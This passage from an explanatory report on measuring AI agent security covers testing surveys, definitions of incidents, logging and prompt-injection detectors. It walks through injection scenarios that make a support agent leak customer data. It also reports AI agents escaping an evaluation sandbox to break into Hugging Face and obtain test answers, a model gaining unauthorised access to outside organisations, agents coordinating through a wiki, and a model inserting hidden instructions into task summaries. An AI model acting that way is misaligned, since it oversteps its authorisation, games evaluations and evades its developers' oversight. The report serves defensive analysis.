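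Only four products (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a system card for the agent itself. Other developers tended to rely on documents about the underlying model, which can't show what an agent does once it has tools, memory and permissions. Enterprise agents, which businesses would use to build something like the invented company's support agent, had the highest share of empty safety entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

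Perplexity's Comet browser is an example of partial disclosure. Perplexity has published research on reducing prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no third-party testing. Outside researchers had found several prompt injection vulnerabilities in the browser during 2025.

A developer with an empty entry may still have run the test. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when asked to correct their entries. Some companies presumably test a great deal and publish nothing. But nine of the 30 agents came with results on capability benchmarks, so a lack of time to write up tests doesn't convincingly excuse all of the developers. The index is also a snapshot, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since published injection results for several newer models.

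Even with good disclosure from the developer, the invented company would still have work to do. Staufer and colleagues point out that the supplier of an agent-building platform cannot anticipate every use, while the business that deploys the agent cannot inspect the underlying model. Neither can test the whole system alone, but only the company knows about the delivery notes.

### What HackerOne's survey measured

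The most detailed figures on how much companies test come from HackerOne, which sells AI red-teaming, bug bounties and other security testing. It surveyed 303 security leaders in January and February 2026 and announced that 66% formally test at least 61% of their AI systems. The next day, IT Brief New Zealand's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026) reported that 89% of organisations lack comprehensive testing.

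Both could be true if "comprehensive" meant testing nearly everything, but the 89% in HackerOne's press release is a different statistic, the share of security leaders at organisations with low testing coverage who reported an AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year. HackerOne's headline probably added to the confusion by referring to 89% of organisations "that lack testing" reporting "more frequent" attacks. The figure does not measure frequency, and an organisation that formally tests 60% of its systems does not lack testing.

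The "AI Security Gap" in the announcement has two meanings. HackerOne describes a gap of 28 points, which is the difference between the 94% of organisations that added AI systems and the 66% that test at least 61% of them. This difference isn't meaningful, because a company that added one AI system and tests all its AI systems belongs to both groups. *The Expanding AI Attack Surface*, HackerOne's web page for the full report, more usefully defines an organisation as being in the gap if it tests 60% or less of its AI systems, as about a third of respondents did.

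Neither the press release nor that page gives the wording of the questions or defines formal testing, so a respondent could have counted an annual penetration test, a scan for outdated software or a month of adaptive attacks. The survey also asked about shares of systems, not versions. The invented company could truthfully have answered 80%, or 64% after finding its unlisted systems, and either answer would put it in the better-tested group without showing that only 24% of its versions had been tested.

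The term "attack or vulnerability" is also broad. According to Stephens, the most common types were infrastructure weaknesses and misuse of agents (51%), hallucinations and unsafe outputs (46%), and prompt injection, jailbreaks and similar attacks (40%). A chatbot that invented a refund policy with no attacker involved might therefore count. This breadth helps explain why 84% of all respondents reported at least one attack or vulnerability.

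Singh and Bozdemir describe the sample in most detail in *From Guardrails to Proof*. Respondents worked in six countries, at organisations with at least $250 million in revenue, and 37% were in technology. The article also uses HackerOne's research to introduce a new prompt injection testing product. This commercial interest is a good reason to look closely at how HackerOne interprets the answers, though it doesn't make the answers false.

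### Whether wider testing reduces incidents

HackerOne found that organisations testing at least 91% of their AI systems were 16% less likely to report an incident, and says this demonstrates that coverage reduces the likelihood. The report's web page gives the 16% figure for organisations "testing most systems", which seems to mean only the 91% group, not everyone testing at least 61%. An attack or vulnerability was reported by 84% of all respondents and 89% of the low-coverage group. The rate in the remaining two-thirds must therefore have been about 81%, which is only 9% lower than 89%.

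HackerOne's announcement doesn't give the group sizes, but invented ones can illustrate the result. Suppose 87 of the 303 respondents tested at least 91% of their systems and 64 of them (74%) reported an attack or vulnerability, compared with 190 of the other 216 (88%). These figures match both the 16% and the overall 84%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 4 to 25 percentage points, so the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size would be very uncertain.

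Testing could plausibly reduce the number of successful attacks, because a company that tests a system finds weaknesses it can then fix. But the same result has several other possible explanations.

Companies with few AI systems can test all of them more easily, and they also have fewer systems to attack. HackerOne found that organisations with eight to ten systems reported 82% more types of attack than those with two. Suppose testing had no effect, and 70% of companies with few systems reported an attack, compared with 90% of companies with many. If companies with few systems made up 80% of the high-coverage group and 10% of the other group, the two groups would report rates of 74% and 88%, as in the example above. That mix is rather lopsided, so the number of systems might explain only part of the difference. Bigger security budgets, better engineers and less risky uses of AI could explain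 more of it.

Reporting habits could matter too. A company with a formal testing programme may define incidents more strictly and send hallucinations to the product team, so that its security leader doesn't count them. People also differ in how favourably they see their own organisation. In Cyentia Institute and Cobalt Labs' *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), 57% of senior executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing security findings, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. Someone who overestimates the share of systems tested may also underestimate the number of attacks.

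Detection effort probably biases the result in the opposite direction. Companies that test a lot may also monitor a lot and notice attacks that others miss. HackerOne's outcome also includes vulnerabilities, which testing is supposed to find. Both would make well-tested companies look worse, so the true benefit of testing could be larger than 16%. But a company that spent its whole security budget on testing might monitor little and so report few attacks.

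The order of events is also unclear. A company that was attacked last summer may then have searched for forgotten systems, found a dozen, and reported low coverage in January. In that case, the attack would have lowered the coverage figure.

Stephens mentions that attacks and costs rose with the number of AI systems even as organisations used more testing methods, which doesn't fit easily with a simple account in which more testing leads to fewer incidents. He takes this as a sign that large deployments need better-organised testing. He may be right, but the result also shows how easily the number of systems can obscure any effect of testing. The survey is weak evidence that wider testing prevents incidents, and it can't measure the size of any effect.

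A company with many similar agents could run a better study by choosing at random which half to test and fix first, monitoring both halves in the same way, and comparing confirmed hijacks after three months. It would need a lot of traffic because hijacks may be rare, and it should not leave a dangerous weakness in place for the sake of the experiment.

### Evidence from governments, auditors and penetration tests

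The UK government's survey has a better sample than HackerOne's for describing businesses in general. The research firm Ipsos conducted it between August and December 2025, using a representative sample that included 2,112 businesses. Among those using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices or processes to manage its risks, 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to. These practices could be anything from a rule about confidential data to a red-team exercise, so the share that test is unknown, though it is presumably below 24%. HackerOne's figure of 66% is compatible with these results because HackerOne surveyed only large organisations, while most British businesses are tiny.

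In late 2025, APRA reviewed AI use at selected large banks, insurers and pension funds and found gaps in the scope and coverage of their security testing. Firms also relied on small-sample or point-in-time checks, which APRA considers poorly suited to models whose behaviour can change. Few had continuous validation or monitoring, and many internal audit teams lacked the skills to examine agents. In its letter, APRA doesn't report how many firms had each problem, but these firms were among the largest it supervises and probably had more resources than most.

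SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, surveyed 536 practitioners with sponsorship from 14 technology and security companies. It found that 76% had a role in governing their organisation's AI, while more than half said they had no formal audit frameworks to support it. It also found that 61% use AI as a tool in red-team work, but this figure doesn't show how many test AI systems.

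Penetration-test records avoid the problem of self-reporting because professional testers record what they find. The Cyentia Institute analysed more than 16,500 tests that Cobalt ran for nearly 3,000 organisations. Testers rated 32% of findings in AI and language-model systems as high risk, compared with 12% of findings across all tests. CyberCX (2026), an Australian security company, reports that half of its penetration tests of AI applications uncovered at least one severe finding. The rate for web applications was 26%, according to the website Shadow AI Watch. The two companies' percentages are not comparable because Cobalt's is a share of findings and CyberCX's is a share of tests.

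Prompt injection was one of seven recurring types of weakness that CyberCX found in AI systems. In some applications, the model controlled what a user could access, and testers could get it to treat them as a different user. A severe finding may not have involved prompt injection, so neither company's figure is an attack success rate.

Both datasets cover only systems whose owners bought a test, so they can't support Shadow AI Watch's conclusion that deploying an untested AI system means accepting an even chance of a severe vulnerability. Untested systems may be safer than tested ones if companies send their riskiest systems for testing, or less safe if careful companies buy more tests.

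The records give better evidence on whether companies fix what testers find. Organisations had resolved 38% of high-risk findings from Cobalt's AI and language-model tests, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest share for any type of test. The typical organisation resolved 86% of its high-risk findings across all types. Some AI findings may be hard to fix because the weakness lies in a supplier's model, but a company can still restrict what the agent can do. Given these figures, the retest rate is worth reporting even where coverage is high.

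The only figures on the share of deployed AI systems that organisations test seem to come from vendor surveys. No government, regulator or academic group appears to have measured it in 2025 or 2026, and nobody appears to have published version coverage or the age of adaptive tests across companies. The invented company therefore has no sound industry average to compare with its 24%, but it can compare that figure with next quarter's if it counts the five newly found systems both times.

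## Deciding what counts as an AI security incident

The invented company also reported no AI security incidents. Testers can write down what counts as a successful attack before a test starts, but with live traffic, a company may let whoever compiles the annual report decide what counts as an incident. The total can change by thousands depending on how far an attack must get before it counts.

### From attempt to legal threshold

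An attack on the support agent starts as an attempt, when the agent receives the attacker's instruction. The model may follow the instruction, usually by generating a tool call. A control in the surrounding software may block that call. If nothing blocks it, the system completes an unauthorised action, and the resulting harm may reach a threshold set by law.

Suppose the company's monitoring flags 12,000 attempts in an unusually busy month. Assume for now that every flag is correct and that the monitoring misses nothing. The model ignores 11,960 of the attempts and follows the attacker's instruction in the other 40. A rule that restricts outgoing email blocks 37 of the resulting tool calls.

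The other three calls succeed. In two sessions, the kettle email makes the agent send a customer's details to the fake recall desk, and the rule allows it because the attacker has taken over a mailbox at an approved supplier. In the third, an instruction in a delivery note makes the agent change another customer's address, but staff correct it before the parcel leaves.

| Step | Sessions that reach it | Incidents if counting starts here |
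|---|---|---|
| The agent receives an attempt | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| The model follows the instruction | 40 | 40 |
| A control blocks the action | 37 | None: these attacks stop here |
| The system completes an unauthorised action | 3 | 3 |
| The harm reaches the AI law's threshold | 0 | 0 |

The company could therefore report 12,000, 40, 3 or 0 incidents for the same month. The 12,000 mostly reflects how active attackers were, and one person with a mailing script could double it. As in a test, the 40 measures the model and the 3 measures the whole system. Only those 3 are hijacks. The 0 would stay the same if the 3 became 30, so it is almost useless for detecting a decline in security.

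Some surveys blur the steps further by asking about attacks and vulnerabilities in one question, as HackerOne's did.

### What security definitions count

A company could adopt a definition from a recognised body. The obvious candidate is NIST's incident response guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence. To count as an incident, an occurrence must either "actually or imminently" jeopardize, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or violate or imminently threaten to violate the law, security rules or an acceptable use policy.

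The 3 completed actions clearly qualify. Whether the 37 blocked ones do depends on how "imminently" is read. Once the model had generated the call, only one rule kept the attacker from getting the customer's data, which sounds like imminent jeopardy. An engineer could reply that the data was never in jeopardy if the rule blocks such calls every time. One of the guide's examples supports the broader reading. In it, an attacker who obtains administrative credentials at a software provider has caused an incident by putting customers' data at risk, even if no data is stolen.

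The part of NIST's definition about policies could raise the count further. If the company's terms of use forbid customers from manipulating the agent, every hostile message a customer types is a violation, whether or not it works. A company could cite the definition to support a count of 3, 40 or nearly 12,000, so it still has to say which reading it uses.

Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed a definition specifically for AI security incidents as part of a draft reporting scheme. To meet the definition, an event must actually or potentially affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, and it must lead to a listed harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

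The second condition, read literally, excludes a blocked injection because the injection leads to no harm. But Bieringer and colleagues say that the word "potentially" allows vulnerabilities and red-team results to count, and that stricter wording may be desirable later. If a red-team result counts, a real attack that one rule stopped should count too. For the invented month, the literal reading gives at most 3 incidents and the broader reading gives at least 40. A company that used the broader reading would also count its own test findings as incidents, so it would seem less secure the more it tested.

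*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), written by four Deloitte consultants and posted on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, requires that an attack "compromised" the AI system or the data and tools it can reach. That points to 3 incidents, since no data left and no record changed in the blocked cases. However, the paper also lists "a prompt injection" as an example without saying that the injection must succeed, and someone could argue that an attacker who controls the model's output has already compromised its integrity.

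Their definition covers only attack methods that traditional security systems cannot identify. If the company's ordinary email filter could recognise the kettle email, the same leak might no longer count as an AI security incident. The company would do better to define incidents by what happened to its system and customers, and to record separately which tool detected them.

The OECD bases its classification on harm. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, the deletions were an incident because the harm had occurred and the AI system played a pivotal part. A blocked injection would be at most a hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The deletions involved no attacker, so a count that used the OECD's classification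 would mix security failures with ordinary malfunctions.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Legal definitions start counting much later. The EU AI Act's Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
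- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A blocked injection does not count, because none of the listed outcomes has happened. The European Commission's draft guidance treats even unexpected behaviour as a possible "incident or malfunction", according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, but the behaviour must still lead to a listed outcome to count.

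Whether the two leaked customer records count is harder to decide than it looks. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the outcome about fundamental rights, unlike the other three, doesn't include the word "serious". Taken literally, it might cover a leak affecting one person. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft guidance would limit it to significant infringements on a large scale, which would exclude a leak affecting two customers.

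The Act attaches this definition to two duties. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says the duty applies from August 2026, but amendments have since superseded that date. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and set fixed delays for the high-risk rules.

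The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products covered by EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so its reporting duty presumably has no practical effect before those dates, though a provider should check the amended text. As of October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the final guidance.

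The currently relevant reporting duty in the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to track, document and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which many of these providers have signed, sets specific deadlines, including five days for cybersecurity breaches, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

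Jones Walker gives reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days for incidents involving high-risk systems. *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, an article in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, explains that providers usually have 15 days after learning of an incident, or 10 if someone died. The EU AI Act reserves the two-day limit for widespread infringements and disruption of critical infrastructure. The article wrongly applies that limit to any serious incident, which would mean the 15-day limit never applied. A provider that doesn't yet know the cause can send an incomplete report and add to it later.

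| Who must report | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| The same | Death | 10 days |
| The same | Widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (now) | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
| The same, if it has signed the code | Cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
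| The same, if it has signed the code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The invented company rents its model, and a shop's support agent is not in a high-risk field, so the company would owe no report under either duty even if attackers hijacked the agent every day. That would change if the company used a language model to rank job applicants, because employment is a high-risk field. An applicant could attack such a system by hiding an instruction in a CV.

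Other laws may still apply. The EU's data protection law (GDPR) generally requires an organisation to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The two leaked records could therefore require a notification even in a month with no serious incidents under the AI Act. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend working out in advance which notification rules apply to each system.

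### Critical safety incidents under US state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover developers of the most advanced models. The three laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyse in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

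The remaining category covers a model using deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no injury or damage results. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". An ordinary prompt injection against a support agent would not qualify, whether or not a control blocked it.

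| Definition | Does a blocked injection count? | Incidents in the invented month |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Arguable | 3, 40 or close to 12,000 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Not on a literal reading, but yes as they interpret it | At most 3, or at least 40 |
| Meghnagi and colleagues | Probably not | Probably 3 |
| OECD | No, though it may be a hazard | At most 3 |
| EU AI Act | No | 0 |
| The three US state laws | No | 0 |

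Arnold and Llerena criticise the state laws for collecting information mainly after serious harm, when the government and public would know about it anyway. A company that uses a legal threshold for its internal count has the same problem, because its board would probably learn of a serious incident from the news before the count rose above zero.

### Hard cases

Definitions differ on whether EchoLeak, the weakness in Microsoft Copilot, counts as an incident. Demonstrations of it look like a theft, and on Bieringer and colleagues' broad reading, a demonstration is enough. Under NIST's definition, finding a weakness is not normally an incident until someone exploits it, and the OECD's approach requires harm.

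Anyone who lists EchoLeak as an incident should be able to name an organisation that lost data through it. A company that used Copilot before the fix should search its logs from that period for hostile emails and for data leaving soon after Copilot read them. If it finds that a file was stolen, it should record an incident dated to the day of the theft. If it finds nothing, it should record a supplier's vulnerability and how far back the logs go, since finding nothing in one month's logs is weak evidence about the month before.

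It is also unclear whether a jailbreak with no further effect should count as a security incident. Suppose a customer persuades the support agent to write an obscene poem. The agent uses no tools, reveals nobody's data, and shows the poem only to the customer. NIST's definition could include this as a breach of the acceptable use policy, even though nobody's information was in danger. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its policy on assigning CVE numbers to security vulnerabilities and directs people to report them through other channels.

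The company could sensibly do the same and log the poem as misuse. It should reconsider if the reply includes another customer's address or promises a refund the company has to honour. The testers should see the wording either way, because a trick that produces a poem might also trigger the refund tool.

The hardest cases to classify are the 2026 breaches in which developers' own agents entered outside systems during evaluations. In July, OpenAI was testing how well agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolated environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. No human seems to have told them to. Separately, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations,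 according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

According to these accounts, nobody had planted text to take control of the agents, so the breaches don't belong in a count of prompt injections. They were still unauthorised intrusions, and Hugging Face had an incident under NIST's definition. Bieringer and colleagues exclude offensive uses of AI from their scheme, so it would not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Meghnagi and colleagues list "rogue agent deployment" as an example of an AI security incident, which may or may not cover an agent that escapes from a test.

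The law is no clearer. Arnold and Llerena think the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The agents may have deceived their developer, and the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company. However, it is harder to show that a breach that caused little financial damage and no injuries materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

OpenAI notified the European Commission, a spokesman confirmed on 23 July in Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. TNW points out a possible gap, since the duty to report begins when a model goes on the market and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was never released. According to Bot Mutiny,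 the AI Office later asked both companies for more information because it judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

In other cases, the harm was even less obvious. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki to exchange results and leave hints for later agents. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds it hard to fit this into the Act's definition, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running.

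Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* quotes a Commission spokesman confirming, after the wiki story broke, that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said the company had not reported the wiki case. The spokesman may have meant the earlier report about Hugging Face. Euractiv also had confirmation that OpenAI had filed no report about a third case, in which its agents allegedly tried to exploit a security flaw at RubyGems, a software registry. OpenAI said it could not confirm that allegation.

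OpenAI has since set up a separate process for reporting unexpected behaviour by its models, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve, with no fixed deadline for complex ones (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). The Hugging Face breach would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI warns that the published cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs, so their number cannot be used as an incident rate.

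The invented company can take two rules from these cases. First, it should record whether an attacker was involved, so that an agent's mistake, such as emailing the wrong customer, appears in the records but not in the injection total. Second, it should treat a successful test attack as a finding only while the effects stay inside the test. If a tester accidentally connects the test copy to the live mail server and an outsider receives a real customer's address, that is an incident, even though everyone involved worked for the company.

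### A definition the company could use

The company could define an AI security incident as an event in which an attack makes one of its language-model systems complete an action or disclose information without authorisation. An action is complete once it has an effect outside the model, such as an email sent, a refund paid or a record changed. A reply that gives a customer a fraudulent payment address also counts, even though the system used no tool.

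Under this definition, only the 3 completed actions count as incidents. Staff can check without a lawyer whether an email left the system, and the count doesn't rise just because attackers send more mail. But a leaked customer database and a quickly corrected delivery address count the same, so each incident also needs a severity level.

Meghnagi and colleagues describe a method from OWASP that scores an incident from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) on five kinds of impact: the AI's performance, data and intellectual property, availability, reputation and finances, and the effort to repair the damage. The highest score becomes the overall severity, so four low scores don't lower the rating of a serious data leak. A smaller company could use a simpler scale with the same four levels. The thresholds here are invented. An incident that meets more than one gets the highest level.

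| Severity | Threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Staff reverse the action before it affects anyone outside the company | They correct a changed delivery address before the parcel leaves |
| 2, medium | It affects up to 10 customers or costs up to $1,000 | The kettle email sends out two customers' details |
| 3, high | It affects 11 to 1,000 customers or costs more than $1,000 | The agent pays 60 fraudulent refunds |
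| 4, critical | It affects more than 1,000 customers or seriously injures anyone | An attacker obtains most of the customer database |

A separate field should record whether the company must notify a regulator and under which law, because legal duties don't depend on this scale. The leak of two customers' details is only level 2, but it could require notification under the GDPR.

#### Near misses

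A near miss is an event in which the model follows the attacker's instruction but a control or a person stops the action before it takes effect. The 37 blocked calls are near misses. An event is only an attempt if a filter removes the hostile text before the model reads it, or if the model reads the text but ignores it.

Some sessions fall in between. In the kettle attack, the agent looks up the customer's record before it tries to send the email. If the rule blocks the email, the lookup has still happened, but the agent had permission to open that record and the data has gone no further than the model's input. The company could call this a near miss, as long as the data doesn't later appear in a reply to someone else.

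The AI Act doesn't mention near misses, but Hennis points out that the Code of Practice for general-purpose models mentions them three times. For example, signatories must reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. The invented company has a similar reason to count near misses. One email rule stopped 37 of the 40 actions, so loosening that rule could turn most of a month's near misses into incidents.

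The company should rate each near miss by what would have happened without the control. Meghnagi and colleagues similarly recommend judging severity partly by the data and resources the model could have reached. A blocked attempt to export the whole customer database deserves more attention than a blocked attempt to send one order number, even though neither caused harm. Managers shouldn't set a target for keeping near misses low, because the easiest way to meet it is to stop recording them.

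#### Grouping repeated attempts

The count also depends on what the company treats as one incident. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, one of OpenAI's first published cases covered 27 task summaries into which a model had inserted unrelated instructions. The wiki case involved 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo. A company could count that as one incident, as 3,103 (one per agent) or as 14,666 (one per edit).

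Official guidance may not help much. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidance for focusing on failures by one system on one occasion, when repeated interactions between systems can add up to serious harm.

The invented company could count events as one incident if they use the same attack, even reworded, against the same weakness before the company fixes it. The two leaks through the kettle email are then one incident, and the changed delivery address is another. If the kettle email works again after the company has announced a fix, that is a new incident, because otherwise the count wouldn't show that the fix had failed.

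Severity should reflect the whole group. If the kettle email leaked one customer's details in each of 60 sessions, recording them separately would produce 60 medium-severity incidents, and the board might never discuss any of them. Grouping them produces one high-severity incident that affected 60 customers. The company should always report the number of completed actions beside the number of incidents, since a broad grouping rule can make the incident count look low in almost any month. It should group near misses in the same way and keep their raw number too.

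#### Two dates for every incident

Each entry needs the date the incident occurred and the date the company discovered it. Meghnagi and colleagues imagine a company that learns attackers have been exploiting an injection against its assistant for three weeks. The date of the first successful attack shows which version was live and which test should have caught the weakness. The date of discovery matters for legal deadlines, which generally run from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. For a grouped incident, the company should record the dates of the first and last occurrences.

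Bieringer and colleagues' scheme allows an interval or "unknown" as an incident's date, which is better than forcing staff to guess. They also ask for the exact model version and, for language models, suggest including the system prompt. With these details, testers can try to reproduce the attack on the right version.

Suppose the busy month was March, and the company discovered the kettle leaks on 2 April. The leaks belong in March's count, so the company has to correct any report for March it has already issued. The corrected entry would show 12,000 attempts, 37 near misses, and two incidents covering 3 completed actions. One incident is medium severity and the other low, and neither is reportable under the AI Act. The entry would also record whether the company had to notify the data protection regulator of the medium one. The 72-hour notification period for that incident began on 2 April.

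## Detecting injection attacks in live traffic

The company's March entry of 12,000 attempts and two incidents depends on the assumption that monitoring detected every attack and raised no false alarms. No real monitoring works that well. A hijack is counted as an incident only if a detector flags it or a person notices it, someone investigates, and the logs contain enough evidence to confirm it.

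### What the company has to log

If staff suspect that the kettle email leaked a customer's address, they have to show three things to confirm a hijack. These are that the agent read the attacker's text, that it then did something neither the customer nor the operator had asked for, and that the action took effect.

| Record | What it shows in the kettle case |
|---|---|
| Prompts, including the system prompt in force | The customer asked about a fault, and the operator never mentioned a recall desk |
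| Retrieved content and its source | The agent read the attacker's email before it acted |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | The agent sent the customer's record to the attacker's address, and the mail server accepted the message |
| The model's raw output | What the customer saw |
| Model and configuration versions | Which system the testers need in order to reproduce the attack |
| Approvals | Whether an employee approved the email |

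Tool-call arguments are easy to leave out of a log, but staff need them to tell a hijacked session from a harmless one. A log that records only "email tool called" looks the same in both cases because it omits the recipient. Raw output matters too, because staff can't recreate it reliably. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), guidance from an industry group, notes that a model generally won't give exactly the same output twice, even for the same input. A rerun in which the agent behaves well therefore doesn't clear the original session.

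The agent's own account of its actions is weak evidence. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a paper on reconstructing agents' actions from logs, notes that an explanation records only what the agent said. The paper's method is to find where a value, such as the destination account of a transfer, appeared before the agent used it. If the "recall desk" address appears in a stranger's email but nowhere in the customer's message or the operator's instructions, the agent almost certainly got it from the email.

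Basic records need little storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an illustrative figure of 512 bytes for each recorded movement of data. At 20 movements per session, the invented company would store about 10 gigabytes a month. These records include the source of each piece of text and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes), but not the text itself.

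Logging also has to be in place before the attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that agent developers should build the logging and that organisations deploying agents should configure and protect it. A company buying an agent should therefore check before launch that it can export the agent's tool arguments. OWASP's *Input threats* adds that the records should be kept in tamper-evident storage that the agent cannot modify.

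### Privacy and retention limits

A complete log is a second copy of everything customers have told the agent, so it is also a target for thieves. The GDPR also generally forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. When full prompts are too sensitive to keep, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, suggests that organisations keep either a redacted copy or a hash of the prompt with the time, user and model.

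Hashing and redaction both lose evidence. With a hash, staff can check whether a session contained a text they already have, but they can't recover a text they don't have. That is enough if the attacker's email is still in the mailbox, but not if the injection was on a web page that has since changed. Redaction can be worse, because software that masks every email address to protect customers will also mask the attacker's, and the record will show only that the agent sent an email. The company could instead replace each address with a consistent code, keep the key separately, and record whether the recipient's address was on the customer's file.

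It could also keep different records for different periods, such as full text for 90 days, and tool calls, hashes and versions for two years. If staff discovered a leak after five months, they could still find out which sessions had retrieved the email and where the data went, but not what the customers had typed. Both periods are invented, and a lawyer should check the real ones. Once an investigation starts, staff need a way to suspend routine deletion, which OWASP calls a forensic hold.

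### Four kinds of detector

An input classifier scores text before the agent reads it, and a tool-call monitor examines what the agent does. Other rules restrict what data can leave the system. Users also report problems they notice.

| Detector | Hijacks it tends to miss |
|---|---|
| Input classifier | Those whose text differs from its training examples |
| Tool-call monitor | Those that need no tool, or whose action resembles what the customer asked for |
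| Rules on outgoing data | Those that send nothing out, or that use a permitted destination |
| User reports | Those with no visible effect on the user |

#### Input classifiers

Input classifiers are popular because a company can add one without changing its agent. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of them on the kind of text that agents' tools return, and their false-positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a tool's message that a password had been updated. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks because most tasks involve several outputs. The invented company also has to convert its false-alarm rate per output into a rate per session. If each output has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a session with five outputs has a 4.9% chance of at least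 one.

Liu then set each classifier's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate and measured how many injections it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. Its training data included more than 1,100 BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs, trained on agent-style text, caught 82.2% in AgentDojo and all the injections in a simulated customer-service benchmark, but 37.7% in BIPIA. Apart from PIGuard, every approach missed most injections that asked for a harmless task unrelated to the user's. Liu used only fixed attacks and describes the detection rates as upper bounds.

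A missed attack does more damage if other software relies on the detector's score. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines cases in which a detector gives a real attack a low score and the system treats that score as strong evidence of safety. The company shouldn't relax its email rule just because a classifier found nothing.

Simpler checks can help with structured data. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends flagging tool outputs with unexpected fields, wrong data types or oversized text. A two-page delivery note, for example, is worth reviewing for its length alone.

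#### Monitors of tool calls

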